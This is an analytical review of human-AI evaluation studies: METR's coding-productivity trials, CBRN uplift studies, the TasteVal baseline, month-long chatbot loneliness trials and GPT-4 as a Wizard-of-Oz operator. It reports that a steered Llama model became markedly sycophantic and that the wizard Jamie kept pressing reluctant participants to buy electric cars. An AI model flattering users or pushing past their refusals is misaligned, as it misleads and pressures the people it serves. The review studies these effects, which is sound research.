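Becker, Rush and colleagues ran the trial for METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, and reported it in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). The 16 developers had worked for an average of five years on large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and help improve. Each developer listed real tasks the project needed, such as fixing a bug, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI for that task. The developers completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. The tasks took about two hours each, and METR paid the developers $150 an hour.

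On tasks randomly assigned to allow AI, developers could use any tool they liked, or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. The developers had expected AI to shorten the work by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had done so by 20%. Among outside experts, economists had predicted a 39% saving in time and machine-learning researchers 38%.

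A simple comparison of average times gives a slowdown of 34%, but the coin flips happened to put slightly longer tasks in the AI group. The team corrected for this with a regression:

log(time) = α + β × AI + δ × log(forecast time without AI)

AI is 1 if the developer could use AI tools and 0 otherwise, and e^β − 1 converts the effect into a percentage. The estimate of β was about 0.174, and e^0.174 − 1 ≈ 0.19. Developers made the forecasts before the coin flip, so correcting for them can't introduce bias. It also makes the estimate more precise, because the forecasts correlated at about 0.6 with the actual times.

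Fixing the tasks in advance was another good decision. Some earlier studies of AI and programming counted lines of code, which AI can increase even when no more work gets done. Developers in this trial wrote 47% more code per forecast hour when they could use AI. That difference was not statistically significant, but a study that counted lines might have reported it as a gain in productivity.

### What more tasks can't fix

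Every developer worked under both conditions, so differences in their overall speed largely cancel out. The 246 tasks also give a much more precise estimate than 16 people doing one task each would.

The published interval is still probably too narrow, because it treats the tasks as independent although the same 16 people did them all. AI may help some developers and slow others down, and a different 16 might have had a different average. If τ is the standard deviation of AI's effect between developers, on the same logarithmic scale as β, the margin of error for developers of this kind is roughly

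1.96 × √(0.079² + τ²/16)

The published interval implies the standard error of 0.079. Nobody knows τ, but 0.2 seems plausible, meaning that AI's effect typically varies by about 20% from one developer to another. With that value, the interval runs from 1% faster to 43% slower, so it now includes zero. More tasks per person would shrink only the first term. Even with unlimited tasks, the interval would run from about 8% to 31% slower.

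The evidence that these developers misjudged AI's effect is therefore stronger than the evidence that AI slowed them down, since a true saving of 20% is far outside either interval. In a survey, the same developers would have reported that AI made them a fifth faster.

A sample of sixteen people is also too small to show who benefits from AI. Becker and colleagues examined 20 possible explanations for the slowdown and found some evidence for five, including the developers' deep knowledge of their own projects and the tools' unreliability (developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions). They warned that they had too little data to test so many. For example, only one developer had more than 50 hours of experience with Cursor, and that developer was faster with AI. Practice may have made the difference, but the developer may also have become worse at working without AI, or may have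 been unusual in some other way.

### Developers who would not work without AI

The trial tested the tools of February to June 2025, which developers have long since replaced. METR started a second trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. They completed more than 800 tasks, again with a random decision about AI for each, but for $50 an hour. METR (2026) reported the results:

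| Trial | Change in time when AI was allowed | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early 2025, 16 developers | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Late 2025, 10 returning developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Late 2025, 47 new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

METR considers the later figures unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those who took part said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One admitted to avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours without it. Another never completed any of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI.

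Suppose a developer has ten two-hour tasks, and AI would halve the time for four of them and make no difference to the other six. Using AI for all ten would save four of the 20 hours, or 20%. If the developer submits only the other six tasks, even a perfectly run trial will find no saving, and collecting thousands more tasks in the same way won't correct the error.

METR thinks AI was probably speeding developers up by early 2026, and by more than the trial measured. That is reasonable because the people and tasks missing from the trial are mostly those for which AI helps a lot, but nobody can say how much larger the true effect is. The lower pay probably also discouraged some people from taking part. Developers who ran several AI agents at once also had trouble saying how long each task took. The returning developers' result differs from the first trial's by about 2.3 standard errors, which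 is more than chance usually produces, but six of the original 16 were missing and the tasks were new.

METR is considering shorter, more intensive trials, possibly with higher pay. It is also considering assigning the tasks itself, which would stop developers from holding back the ones that suit AI but would make the work less realistic. It could also have each developer work entirely with AI or entirely without it, but that would make it harder to recruit people who depend on AI and would lose the precision of having each person work both ways. Assigning tasks and paying well looks like the best compromise, because researchers would at least know which tasks were missing and could count the people who declined. HRI researchers have probably seldom had this problem, since few of their participants depend on a robot so much that they refuse to work without it.

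### Laboratory studies with eight or ten people

AI companies and governments also use uplift studies to test whether a model could help a beginner do something dangerous. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) compare studies of whether AI makes it easier to misuse chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials. Their list includes trials by Anthropic, OpenAI, the research organization RAND, Los Alamos National Laboratory and a team led by Hong, as well as their own trial for Amazon.

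| Study | Participants | Design | Statistical analysis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, 2025 | 8 | Controlled laboratory study | None reported |
| Los Alamos, 2025 | 10 | Pilot laboratory trial | Counts of passes and failures |
| Anthropic, 2025 | 8–10 per condition | Controlled trial and expert testing | Ratios only |
| RAND, 2024 | 15 teams | Randomized planning exercise | Comparison of averages |
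| Anthropic, 2024 | 30 | Controlled trial with experts in three groups | Not specified |
| OpenAI, 2024 | 100 | Randomized trial with experts and students | Several tests, with correction |
| Hong and colleagues, 2026 | 153 | Preregistered laboratory trial | Two kinds of statistical model |
| Gupta and colleagues, 2026 | 527 teams | Three groups, graders unaware of group | Rank tests, with correction |

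*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes the Los Alamos pilot. Ten employees with no laboratory experience attempted a common three-day exercise, five with ChatGPT o1 and the internet and five with the internet alone. On the first attempt, three people with ChatGPT and one without it finished. After a second attempt, the totals were four with ChatGPT and three without. A final check confirmed success for three people with ChatGPT and two without.

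All three comparisons favor ChatGPT, but only by one or two people. With five people in each group, a standard exact test gives p ≈ .52 for three successes against one. Even four against none would only just reach significance, at p ≈ .048. Staff also helped people who got stuck, which could have hidden some of ChatGPT's benefit.

According to Gupta and colleagues, the larger of Anthropic's two 2025 studies found uplift ratios of 2.53 for one model and 1.70 for another. A ratio of 1 would mean AI made no difference. The study had 8 to 10 people per condition and only descriptive statistics, so a reader can't tell whether the first model really helped more than the second.

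The Amazon trial was much larger, with 527 teams, but they were divided among four kinds of weapon and three groups, leaving 35 to 49 teams in each group for each weapon. The teams wrote plans, and specialists graded them without knowing which teams had used the model. One group worked without the model on the first day and with it on the second, so the researchers could separate help in writing a plan from help in improving one. They counted a benefit as material only if it was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, was at least 10% of the grading scale and appeared in both comparisons. The benefit met this standard for one of the four kinds of weapon, and Amazon changed the model and retested it before wider release.

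Such a strict rule produces few false alarms, but it can easily miss a moderate effect, which is usually the more dangerous mistake in a safety test.

### Description or statistical power

Romero-Severson and colleagues concluded from their pilot that uplift studies shouldn't aim for statistical power. They argue that a single hypothesis test isn't worth much because people vary too much in aptitude and motivation, and success is too hard to measure. They would rather divide a task into stages, record the mistakes people make at each one and watch how they use the AI. A handful of people is enough to reveal some problems. In early sessions, for example, they tried a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak, and it often told volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had no red button.

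*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) takes nearly the opposite view. Its 33 guidelines tell researchers to register their plans, check whether the control group is secretly using AI and specify in advance which subgroups they will compare. For new claims about AI's effects, the guidelines replace the usual .05 threshold with .005. They also advise planning for an effect of d = 0.3 to 0.4 when there is little earlier evidence. With 80% power, the required sample is about

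n per group ≈ 2 × (2.81 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 26.6 / d²

This comes to between 166 and 296 people per group, or roughly 330 to 590 in total. Even the laboratory trial with 153 people falls well short. The interval in METR's first trial implies a p-value of about .03, which would count as only suggestive under the guidelines. Detecting a 19% slowdown at the stricter threshold would have taken about 670 tasks, even if the tasks were independent. METR's second trial had more than 800 tasks but was still unreliable, because a larger sample doesn't correct for the tasks that developers held back.

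The two sides partly agree on the value of describing what people do. The guidelines also ask for screen recordings, chat logs and interviews, to explain why an effect occurred. Romero-Severson and colleagues accept that a larger study will capture more of what people do, and they suggest a rule for choosing its size. They reason that someone who has a 1% chance of giving up after each failure will try about 100 times, so a success rate of 1% per attempt matters, and about 100 people should use the AI. But if 100 people make one attempt each, the chance of seeing at least one such success is only 63%, so by their own reasoning the study needs more people.

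The disagreement is about whether anyone needs a yes-or-no answer. Romero-Severson and colleagues say regulators and designers don't currently use these studies for "go/no-go" decisions. The Amazon trial is a counterexample, because the company set thresholds in advance and used the results to decide what to change before release. A description of people's mistakes can't show whether a model has crossed such a threshold.

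But the .005 threshold also poorly suits this kind of decision. It reduces the risk of announcing an effect that isn't there, but makes a study more likely to miss a real danger. It would be better to decide how much uplift is tolerable and then test whether the data rule out anything larger. The guidelines mention this method, called an equivalence test, as an option for small effects. It often needs a large sample too, but a small study would then produce an inconclusive result instead of a falsely reassuring one.

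A team that only wants to describe behavior could also give every participant the AI. If all ten people in the Los Alamos pilot had used ChatGPT, the study would have had an 89% chance of revealing a problem that affects one user in five, compared with 67% for the five who did use it. The team would have lost the control group, which shows what mistakes beginners make without ChatGPT, but five people give only a rough idea of that.

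Romero-Severson and colleagues also propose running one or more large studies, perhaps shared among several institutions, and using the results to build benchmarks that testers can rerun on each new model. This would be a better use of money than a new ten-person trial for every model. Testers would still need to check the benchmarks occasionally against results from people, since the medical-advice trial showed how poorly a test without users can predict results with them.

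### The best of about three experts

Small human samples can also affect benchmarks, because testers often compare models' scores with people's. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well models choose experiments in AI research. A model proposes experiments for one of eight research problems, and a separate AI coding agent, the same in every run, carries them out. Each run has 40 hours on one H100, an AI chip. A model that needs 10 chip-hours to reach a score that takes an expert 20 is twice as efficient. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the human baseline, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37.

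The researchers took the best human attempt on each problem as the baseline. They had 24 experts for eight problems, with at least two on each, so the baseline is the best of about three people per problem. Readers could easily mistake it for the best of 24, which would be a much tougher comparison.

If three experts need 20, 30 and 40 chip-hours to reach some score and a model needs 10, the model is twice as efficient as the best expert and three times as efficient as the average one. If 24 experts had tried, the best might have needed only 12 hours, making the model only 1.2 times as efficient as the best expert. If ability follows a bell curve, the best of three people will be about 0.85 standard deviations above average, and the best of 24 about 1.95.

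So the 2.3 probably understates Opus 5.5's advantage over a typical recruited expert, but it doesn't show that the model would beat the best of a large group. The human standard also varies between problems, because the best of two people is usually worse than the best of four. The best attempt partly reflects luck, which favors the humans because the model's figure is an average of up to six runs per problem. The researchers recalculated the result with different selections of the eight problems, so the confidence interval reflects some of that luck, but not how the result would change with a stronger pool of experts.

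A larger baseline would be expensive, since each human run cost $9,123 on average, compared with $282 for Opus 5.5. At the human price, 24 runs cost about $220,000, and having 24 experts attempt every problem would cost about $1.75 million. Jaffe and Sherburn plot the human results, which vary widely. A headline comparison with the average expert as well as the best would have made the 2.3 easier to interpret at no extra cost.

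The experts handled small samples better than at least one of the models. In the runs the researchers reviewed, the strongest experts first measured how much a result varied by chance, then ignored any single-run improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether an improvement was due to chance.

### Testing Collins's criticism

Collins thinks that research on how people work with AI has ignored psychology's replication crisis. He criticizes its weak theories, small samples, lack of preregistered studies, and analyses flexible enough to produce almost any result. Fewer than 10% of the papers he read had openly available data. When he emailed many of the researchers to ask for data and materials, about 20% sent them within a day, but most never replied.

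His complaint about small samples applies to most of these trials. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) describes an even smaller trial than the Los Alamos pilot, in which five people tried to reproduce the computations in 20 scientific papers, with and without AI agents. The agents helped significantly, but all five participants co-authored the study, so they may have worked harder or reported more favorably when they had the AI. As in METR's trial, the many tasks partly compensated for the small number of participants, but 20 papers and five co-authors are too few to show which researchers or fields would benefit most.

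The complaint about secrecy fits much less well. METR published the data from both its trials and said that the second was unreliable. The Los Alamos paper lists every participant's result, and the team with five co-authors released detailed logs of its sessions. Jaffe and Sherburn had a good reason to keep their research problems private, since future models could otherwise train on them, but other researchers can't repeat the test. METR's 20 explanations for one surprising result lend some support to the charge of weak theory, although the team called that analysis speculative. These are prominent studies, and the hundreds of less visible papers that Collins read may well be worse.

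Collins doesn't expect many failed replications, because rebuilding another team's software costs too much. He expects practitioners to find out which ideas work and drop the rest. METR's first trial gives a reason to doubt this. Developers believed AI was saving them time when it probably wasn't, and 69% kept using Cursor after the trial ended. They may have had other good reasons, such as finding the work less tiring. Still, people's impressions of a tool are a weak substitute for measuring what it does. Collins also mentions the controlled comparisons that many companies run on their own products, which should work better.

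### Where the small samples come from

There is little sign that language-model researchers picked up the use of small samples from HRI. The 2026 guidelines, for example, draw on software engineering, economics, health science and psychology. The two fields more likely ran into the same problem separately, because each extra participant is expensive in both. In HRI, the money goes to the robot, the room and the assistant's time. In METR's first trial, pay alone was roughly $74,000 for 16 developers, and at that rate 330 developers would cost about $1.5 million.

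A shortage of skilled people explains the small size of METR's sample and the TasteVal baseline. The Los Alamos pilot used beginners, who are easy to find, but it needed supervised laboratory time, which is hard to get. The trial with 153 people shows that a much larger laboratory study is possible with enough funding. Small samples are much harder to justify in studies that need only ordinary adults and a chatbot, since the medical-advice trial recruited well over a thousand people cheaply. When such studies still use a few dozen people, the reason looks more like the habit Collins describes than a shortage of participants.

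Where participants really are scarce, laboratories could share the work. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*, interviewed 16 people who had run uplift studies, and they describe solutions including standard sets of tasks and testing systems that record the exact version of everything a study used. If ten laboratories each gave the same tasks to 16 developers, the combined sample of 160 would reduce the error due to differences between people by about two thirds. The laboratories would all have to test the same version of the model and finish before its provider withdrew it.

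## Month-long trials of chatbot use

Participants in the medical-advice trial used a chatbot once or twice, but many people talk to one every day for months. Two trials in 2025 had people use a chatbot regularly for four weeks to find out how this affected their feelings and social lives. Both had far more participants than a typical robot study.

### Text, voice and loneliness

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), a team from MIT and OpenAI, ran one of the trials, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*. They asked people to talk to GPT-4o for about five minutes a day and randomly assigned them to use text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice. They also randomly assigned each person to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics or anything they liked, which made nine groups. In all, 981 people completed the trial. Questionnaires measured their loneliness,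 how much they socialized with real people, their emotional dependence on the chatbot and whether their use had become a problem.

The first version of the paper, from March 2025, reported that voice seemed to reduce loneliness and dependence compared with text, though the advantage was smaller among heavy users. But the analysis controlled for how long each person used the chatbot, and usage time differed between the groups. Controlling for something the treatment changes can bias the comparison, even when people are randomly assigned to groups.

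Suppose half the participants are lonely, half are not, and no chatbot changes that. With text, the lonely ones chat for 10 minutes a day and the others for 5. Voice is more fun, so with voice the lonely ones chat for 15 minutes and the others for 10. If a researcher compares only people who chat for 10 minutes, all the text users are lonely and none of the voice users are, so voice will appear to reduce loneliness.

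The revised version, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, reports no significant effects of the experimental conditions. With about 327 people in each text or voice group, the trial had 80% power to detect a difference of d ≈ 0.22 between any two of these groups, so it could easily have missed a smaller one. Every group used a chatbot, so the trial also can't show whether four weeks of chatting made people more or less lonely overall.

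The clearest pattern in the revised paper is that people who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, whichever group they were in. The researchers did not randomly assign the amount of use, so this is only a correlation. The chatbot may have made people lonelier, lonely people may have used it more, or something else, such as losing a job, may have caused both the loneliness and the heavier use.

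*How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for 12 months. Its results depended on the measure used. On a single question about emotional isolation, increased chatbot use predicted increased loneliness. On a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, but chatbot use did not significantly predict later connection.

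*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) later analyzed another outcome from the MIT and OpenAI trial. It found that daily conversations made people more inclined to discuss personal issues with an AI and less inclined to discuss them with a person, but only when the conversations turned personal. The result comes from the same 981 people, so it isn't a replication of the trial.

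### One trait at five strengths

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues changed the chatbot's behavior to vary how hard it tried to form a relationship with the user, for example by joking, simulating emotions, claiming to have had personal experiences and showing an interest in the user.

A language model processes text in a series of layers. At each layer, it represents every word or part of a word as a long list of numbers, called activations, and the next layer calculates new numbers from them. A steering vector is another list of the same length. Kirk and colleagues added one to the activations at layer 31 of Llama-3.1-70B, a model that anyone can download and modify:

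new activations = old activations + λ × steering vector

The researchers leave the model unchanged when λ is 0, add the vector once when λ is 1, and subtract it once when λ is −1. The remaining layers then process the altered numbers as usual, so the model still generates its own reply to the user's message.

To find a suitable vector, the team collected pairs of replies to the same message, one relationship-seeking and one impersonal. Training adjusted only the vector, until adding it made the relationship-seeking reply more likely and subtracting it made the impersonal reply more likely. The team trained 32 vectors and chose one that changed the trait strongly with little loss of coherence. In a calibration study with 297 people, ratings of the chatbot's relationship-seeking rose linearly with λ, and its coherence hardly changed.

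This gives researchers the control over behavior that they usually get from a wizard, but participants talk to a real model. A wizard who tries to be half as friendly with one participant as with another will probably not manage it consistently over weeks of conversations. The vector makes the same change every time, though it can't give the model an ability it lacks.

Researchers could more easily give a model written instructions to be friendly, but a user can then ask it to stop. Kirk and colleagues simulated users who demanded a change of style mid-conversation. On a 10-point scale of relationship-seeking, models with written instructions shifted by 3.9 to 4.5 points, and the steered model by less than 0.25. However, the team set λ to 1.5 and −1.5 in this test and kept it between −1 and 1 in the trial, so participants may have been able to change the chatbot's style a little more.

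The vector also made the model more sycophantic, meaning more likely to tell users what they want to hear. Its score on a sycophancy test rose from 36.9% at λ = −1.5 to 88.6% at λ = 1.5, so some participants may have liked the chatbot because it agreed with them. A friendly wizard would probably agree with people more too, but with a model the researchers can measure this side effect automatically. They could then train a second vector that changes friendliness without changing sycophancy, and see whether people react the same way.

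### Less liking and more sadness

In the main trial, 2,028 UK adults signed up to talk to the chatbot for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned each person to one of five values of λ from −1 to 1, to emotional topics or debates about UK policy, and to a chatbot that remembered earlier conversations or one that didn't. The table compares people who had a relationship-seeking version (λ above 0) with those who had an impersonal one (λ below 0).

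| Rating, from 0 to 100 | Relationship-seeking minus impersonal |
| --- | --- |
| Engaging | +7.4 |
| Likeable | +5.4 |
| Helpful | +0.2 (not significant) |
| Felt understood by the AI | +10.3 |
| Sad that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 |
| Likely to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
| AI assistants seem conscious | +11.0 |

People found the chatbot most engaging and became most attached to it at about λ = 0.5, and they liked it less at full strength.

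The effects also changed over the month. At the first session, people found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the impersonal ones. By the twentieth, the gap had narrowed to 4 points, because people had come to find the relationship-seeking versions less engaging and the impersonal ones more so. People also became sadder about the end of each week's conversations, especially with the relationship-seeking versions. Kirk and colleagues compare this with addiction, in which people may want something more while enjoying it less.

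That comparison is too strong for this evidence. Sadness rose mostly in the final week, when people were about to lose daily access to the chatbot, and it is normal to be a little sad when something ends. The team also sorted people by whether their liking and sadness had gone up or down, and found that 23% liked the chatbot less but were sadder to leave it. They estimate that for every 23 people who used the relationship-seeking versions, one extra person ended up in this group. But even a tiny change in each rating could put someone in this group, and the result is significant only by a one-sided test (p = .025), since a two-sided test would give about .05.

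The trial also measured attachment without a questionnaire. On the last day, the researchers told participants that the servers would shut down, and gave them the choice to say goodbye to the chatbot or leave immediately. Their pay was the same either way, so those who said goodbye spent extra time for no extra money. Of those who had chatted for a month, 44% said goodbye. In a separate study of 1,506 people who had only one session, the odds of saying goodbye were about half as high, or roughly 28% of people. So a month of use probably increases attachment, although some people seem to say goodbye out of politeness. The friendly and impersonal versions did not differ significantly on this measure.

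The chatbot's friendliness had no detectable effect on wellbeing. The difference in emotional health was 0.00 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.05, which rules out all but very small effects. A 42-person study would have been too small to rule out larger ones.

The paper's broader claim that a month of AI use brought no benefit has weaker support, because this trial also had no group without a chatbot. Kirk and colleagues used people from the one-session study as a baseline, but they had not randomly assigned people to the two studies. After a month, emotional health was about the same as the baseline among people who discussed emotional topics and slightly better among those who debated policy.

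### How novelty wears off

HRI researchers call people's early excitement about a new machine the novelty effect. *Feeding the Coffee Habit* (2023), a six-week study of a robot barista in a university common room, explains that this excitement fades, so a short study can give a misleading picture of what a robot will be like to live with. Most robot studies involve a single session, which is too short to show the change. In *Long-term interactions with social robots*, Matheus, Ramnauth and colleagues found 120 long-term studies published between 2003 and 2023, but they counted any study with more than three sessions as long-term. *An extended framework for characterizing social robots* (2019) is stricter and requires a long-term interaction to last until the novelty has faded. This is a better definition, although researchers can't know in advance how long that will take.

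Children often lose interest in robots. *A Longitudinal Study of Child Wellbeing Assessment via Online Interactions* (2024) cites one study in which children responded less socially to robot tutors over repeated sessions, and another in which they became more bored with robots at school. But *An Introduction to Causal Inference Methods for Observational Human-Robot Interaction Research* (2023) describes a school robot that formed friendly relationships with many children over two months.

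A robot's influence can also wear off. In tests for *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (2025), robots influenced people's actions a few times, then failed as people adapted. If chatbot users adapt similarly, a single session may overestimate how persuasive a chatbot is.

*Long-term evaluation of a social robot in real homes* describes a study that put 70 robots in people's homes for up to six months. Users' ratings fell at first but rose later. The researchers think people came to like the robot as it became familiar, though the average could also have risen because dissatisfied users had stopped taking part.

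Kirk's results look partly like a novelty effect. Fatigue with the study can't be the whole explanation, because people liked the impersonal versions more as time went on. The gap in how engaging people found the two kinds of chatbot shrank by about 0.36 points per session, and at that rate would have disappeared after another 11 sessions. But early trends don't always continue, as happened with the home robots, and four weeks may have been too short to reveal people's settled opinions.

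Developers often train chatbots on people's ratings of short conversations. Kirk and colleagues point out that such ratings overestimate how much people will like a friendly chatbot after weeks of use. Developers could ask some raters to use the same model for a month and compare their later ratings with their first ones.

### Trials with a group that goes without

Several newer trials compared using a chatbot with another activity. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) had 183 people either talk to a companion chatbot or play word games for 21 days, and found no significant effect on loneliness or social health. If the two groups were about equal in size, a simple comparison would have had only about a 10% chance of detecting an effect of d = 0.1.

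In *Is a random human peer better than a highly supportive chatbot* (Li, Folk and colleagues, 2026), 296 students texted a chatbot, texted another student or wrote in a journal for two weeks. *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that loneliness fell among students who texted a randomly chosen peer but not among those who texted the chatbot.

In the largest trial, described in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, Fréget, Reshef and Senik asked half of 12,365 French adults to have at least one personal conversation a day for 28 days with an AI of their choice. The other half carried on as usual. The researchers had registered the plan in January 2026 as *Generative AI Use and Loneliness*. The people who had the conversations became lonelier and less satisfied with life. According to Osmonbekov, they enjoyed the conversations, but they also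 ate more meals alone and spent less time with friends and family.

This is good evidence that the instruction to have a daily personal conversation caused harm on average, but not that the harm was large, because a trial of this size has 80% power to detect an effect as small as d = 0.05. The instruction also made people think about their problems every day, and Fréget suggested to Osmonbekov that some chats may prolong rumination. A comparison group that wrote about their problems in a journal would have helped show how much of the harm came from the AI.

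In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) recruited 625 regular ChatGPT users, most of whom used it mainly for practical tasks, and used a browser extension to block 36 AI services for either 14 days or one day. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the 14-day group than in the one-day group (p = .028), and people in the 14-day group met more people in person. General wellbeing did not change significantly. Some participants said they had asked friends, family or colleagues for help they would usually have got from AI.

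| Trial | Randomized comparison | Result for loneliness or social health |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fang and colleagues | Text or voice, and kind of topic | No significant differences |
| Kirk and colleagues | How relationship-seeking the chatbot was | No detectable effect |
| Guingrich and Graziano | Companion chatbot or word games | No significant effect |
| Li and colleagues | Chatbot, another student or a journal | Loneliness fell with another student, not with the chatbot |
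| Fréget and colleagues | Daily personal AI chats or usual habits | Loneliness rose with the chats |
| Zhao and colleagues | Two weeks or one day without AI | Loneliness fell more after two weeks without AI |

These results are compatible. The two largest trials that compared heavier with lighter use suggest that AI makes people slightly lonelier, perhaps because it takes up time or replaces small conversations with other people. If so, changing the chatbot's voice or friendliness might make little difference, as Fang and Kirk found.

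Zhao's trial also gives some reason to doubt that heavy use is especially harmful. If each extra hour with AI made people lonelier, the heaviest users should have gained the most from stopping, but daily use made no significant difference (p = .965). At least part of the link between heavy use and loneliness in Fang's trial may therefore come from lonely people using chatbots more. However, people who had had a ChatGPT account for longer did gain more from stopping, and Zhao's participants estimated their own daily use, perhaps inaccurately.

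### Problems in large trials

Large samples make averages more precise, and they let Kirk and colleagues compare five strengths of one trait. But they do little to reduce bias from dropout. In the MIT and OpenAI trial, 2,539 people enrolled and 39% finished. If people who disliked the chatbot were more likely to leave, the results overrepresent those who liked it. Kirk's trial kept about 90% of its participants to the end, helped by weekly bonuses and permission to miss a session each week. Dropout did not differ between its groups.

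In Zhao's trial, 85.9% of the two-week group completed the final survey, compared with 74.3% of the one-day group, probably because the two-week group could earn an $80 bonus and the others only $5.71. A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose that the one-day group had kept as many people as the other group. For the 0.10 difference in loneliness to disappear, the extra people would need to have become less lonely by about

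0.10 × 85.9 / 11.6 ≈ 0.74 standard deviations

more than those who stayed. That is a lot, so uneven dropout probably doesn't explain the whole result. Zhao and colleagues also got similar estimates when they reweighted the data to account for dropout.

Most of the outcomes are still self-reported, and people can misreport their own behavior. Two weeks after Zhao's trial ended, the group that had gone without AI for longer reported much less AI use than the other group. But the ChatGPT records that 326 people shared showed no significant difference in use between the groups. HRI researchers have seen similar conflicts. In *Social Robots in the Wild and the Novelty Effect*, a study of a robot that recommended wine in a supermarket, customers' behavior suggested a very different opinion of the robot than their survey answers did.

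Answers about loneliness can also depend on what people think the study is about. Zhao's participants knew they had given up AI and may have expected to become more sociable. Kirk's participants were less likely to guess what the researchers hoped to find, because they all had a chatbot and couldn't easily tell how theirs differed from other people's.

Payment creates another problem, because someone who is paid to chat every day may keep using a chatbot that they would otherwise have abandoned. Kirk's participants received £12 an hour, and Fang's received $100 for the study. Zhao's trial accepted only people who were willing to give up AI for $40 a week, so it excluded those least willing to go without it. METR's second trial similarly lost developers who wouldn't work without AI.

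Large trials also measure many outcomes, so Kirk and colleagues registered their main tests in advance and adjusted the p-values for groups of related outcomes. But neither a correction for the number of tests nor a large sample can fix a badly chosen analysis. The early claim about voice chatbots, for example, came from a trial with nearly a thousand people.

Companies also keep replacing their models, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. Another team could still repeat Kirk's trial with the original model, Llama-3.1-70B, because anyone who has downloaded it can keep running it, but it is much less capable than the chatbots people use now. Repeating a month-long trial for every new model is expensive, but short experiments are easier to repeat. Shi and colleagues had people talk about an emotional experience for five minutes with either GPT-4o or another person, then repeated the experiment with Claude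 Opus 4.6. In the combined results, people rated the AI's support above a human's only if they had asked to talk to an AI.

Kirk and colleagues also used an inexpensive test to compare their steered model with others. They had GPT-4.1 score how relationship-seeking it and 100 other models were. The typical model released in 2025 scored about the same as the steered model at a steering strength of λ = 0.28, fairly close to the strength at which people became most attached. Developers could run this test on a new model in a day. But to learn whether the score predicts attachment, researchers would have to give people several unsteered models for a month and check whether those with similar scores had similar effects.

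## Language models standing in for operators and participants

A month-long chatbot trial takes thousands of hours of people's time, and a Wizard-of-Oz study also needs a hidden operator. Researchers can now replace either the operator or the participants with a language model. Real participants' reactions can reveal that a model is a poor operator, but when a model replaces the participants, there are no human reactions to check it against.

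### GPT-4 as the wizard

Vrins, Pruss and colleagues (2024), in *Wizard-of-Oz vs. GPT-4*, had 27 people brainstorm with a Furhat robot twice, once controlled by a hidden person and once by GPT-4. Participants found the two versions about equally socially intelligent and tentatively preferred GPT-4. A companion paper, *Social Robots as Creative Partners*, reports that participants also found the two equally creative. The papers share a design and number of participants, so they probably describe the same experiment.

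A non-significant result can't show that two robots are equally good, so the team used a Bayesian analysis to compare how well the data fit "no difference" and "some difference". The team found "substantial" evidence for no difference, which by convention means the data are at least three times as probable under "no difference" as under "some difference". But if each person's two ratings correlate at 0.5, the margin of error with 27 people is about 0.4 standard deviations, so GPT-4 could still have been slightly better or worse. The result also depends on how good the human wizard was.

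Participants could reliably tell which version used a person and which used a model. The two must have behaved differently in ways the ratings didn't capture, so switching from a person to a model halfway through a study would change the experiment.

Fang, Bravo and colleagues (2024), in *On LLM Wizards*, propose testing a model wizard on another model before letting it talk to people. Their GPT-4 wizard, Jamie, had 131 conversations with participants simulated by GPT-4. Software measured how toxic, positive, repetitive and readable the messages were. Jamie's messages weren't toxic, but they became more repetitive. On a scale where 1 means identical in meaning, the similarity between consecutive messages rose from 0.53 early in the conversations to 0.66 near the end. The team then chose the settings that had worked best and had Jamie try to persuade 56 people to get an electric car.

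Jamie repeated itself less with people than with simulated participants, but two experts who read a sample of the transcripts found other problems. Jamie kept politely pushing people who clearly didn't want an electric car, and it assumed that they could afford one and charge it at home overnight. The simulated participants were probably too agreeable to expose this. Their messages averaged 0.71 on a positivity scale from −1 to 1, compared with 0.26 for real participants. Running the test between two models was still worthwhile because it would have caught abusive messages before anyone had to read them.

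Unlike a human wizard, a language model doesn't get tired, and another session usually costs little. It also replies quickly, but many of Jamie's participants guessed that it was a bot because it typed faster than a person could. Researchers can fix that by adding a delay.

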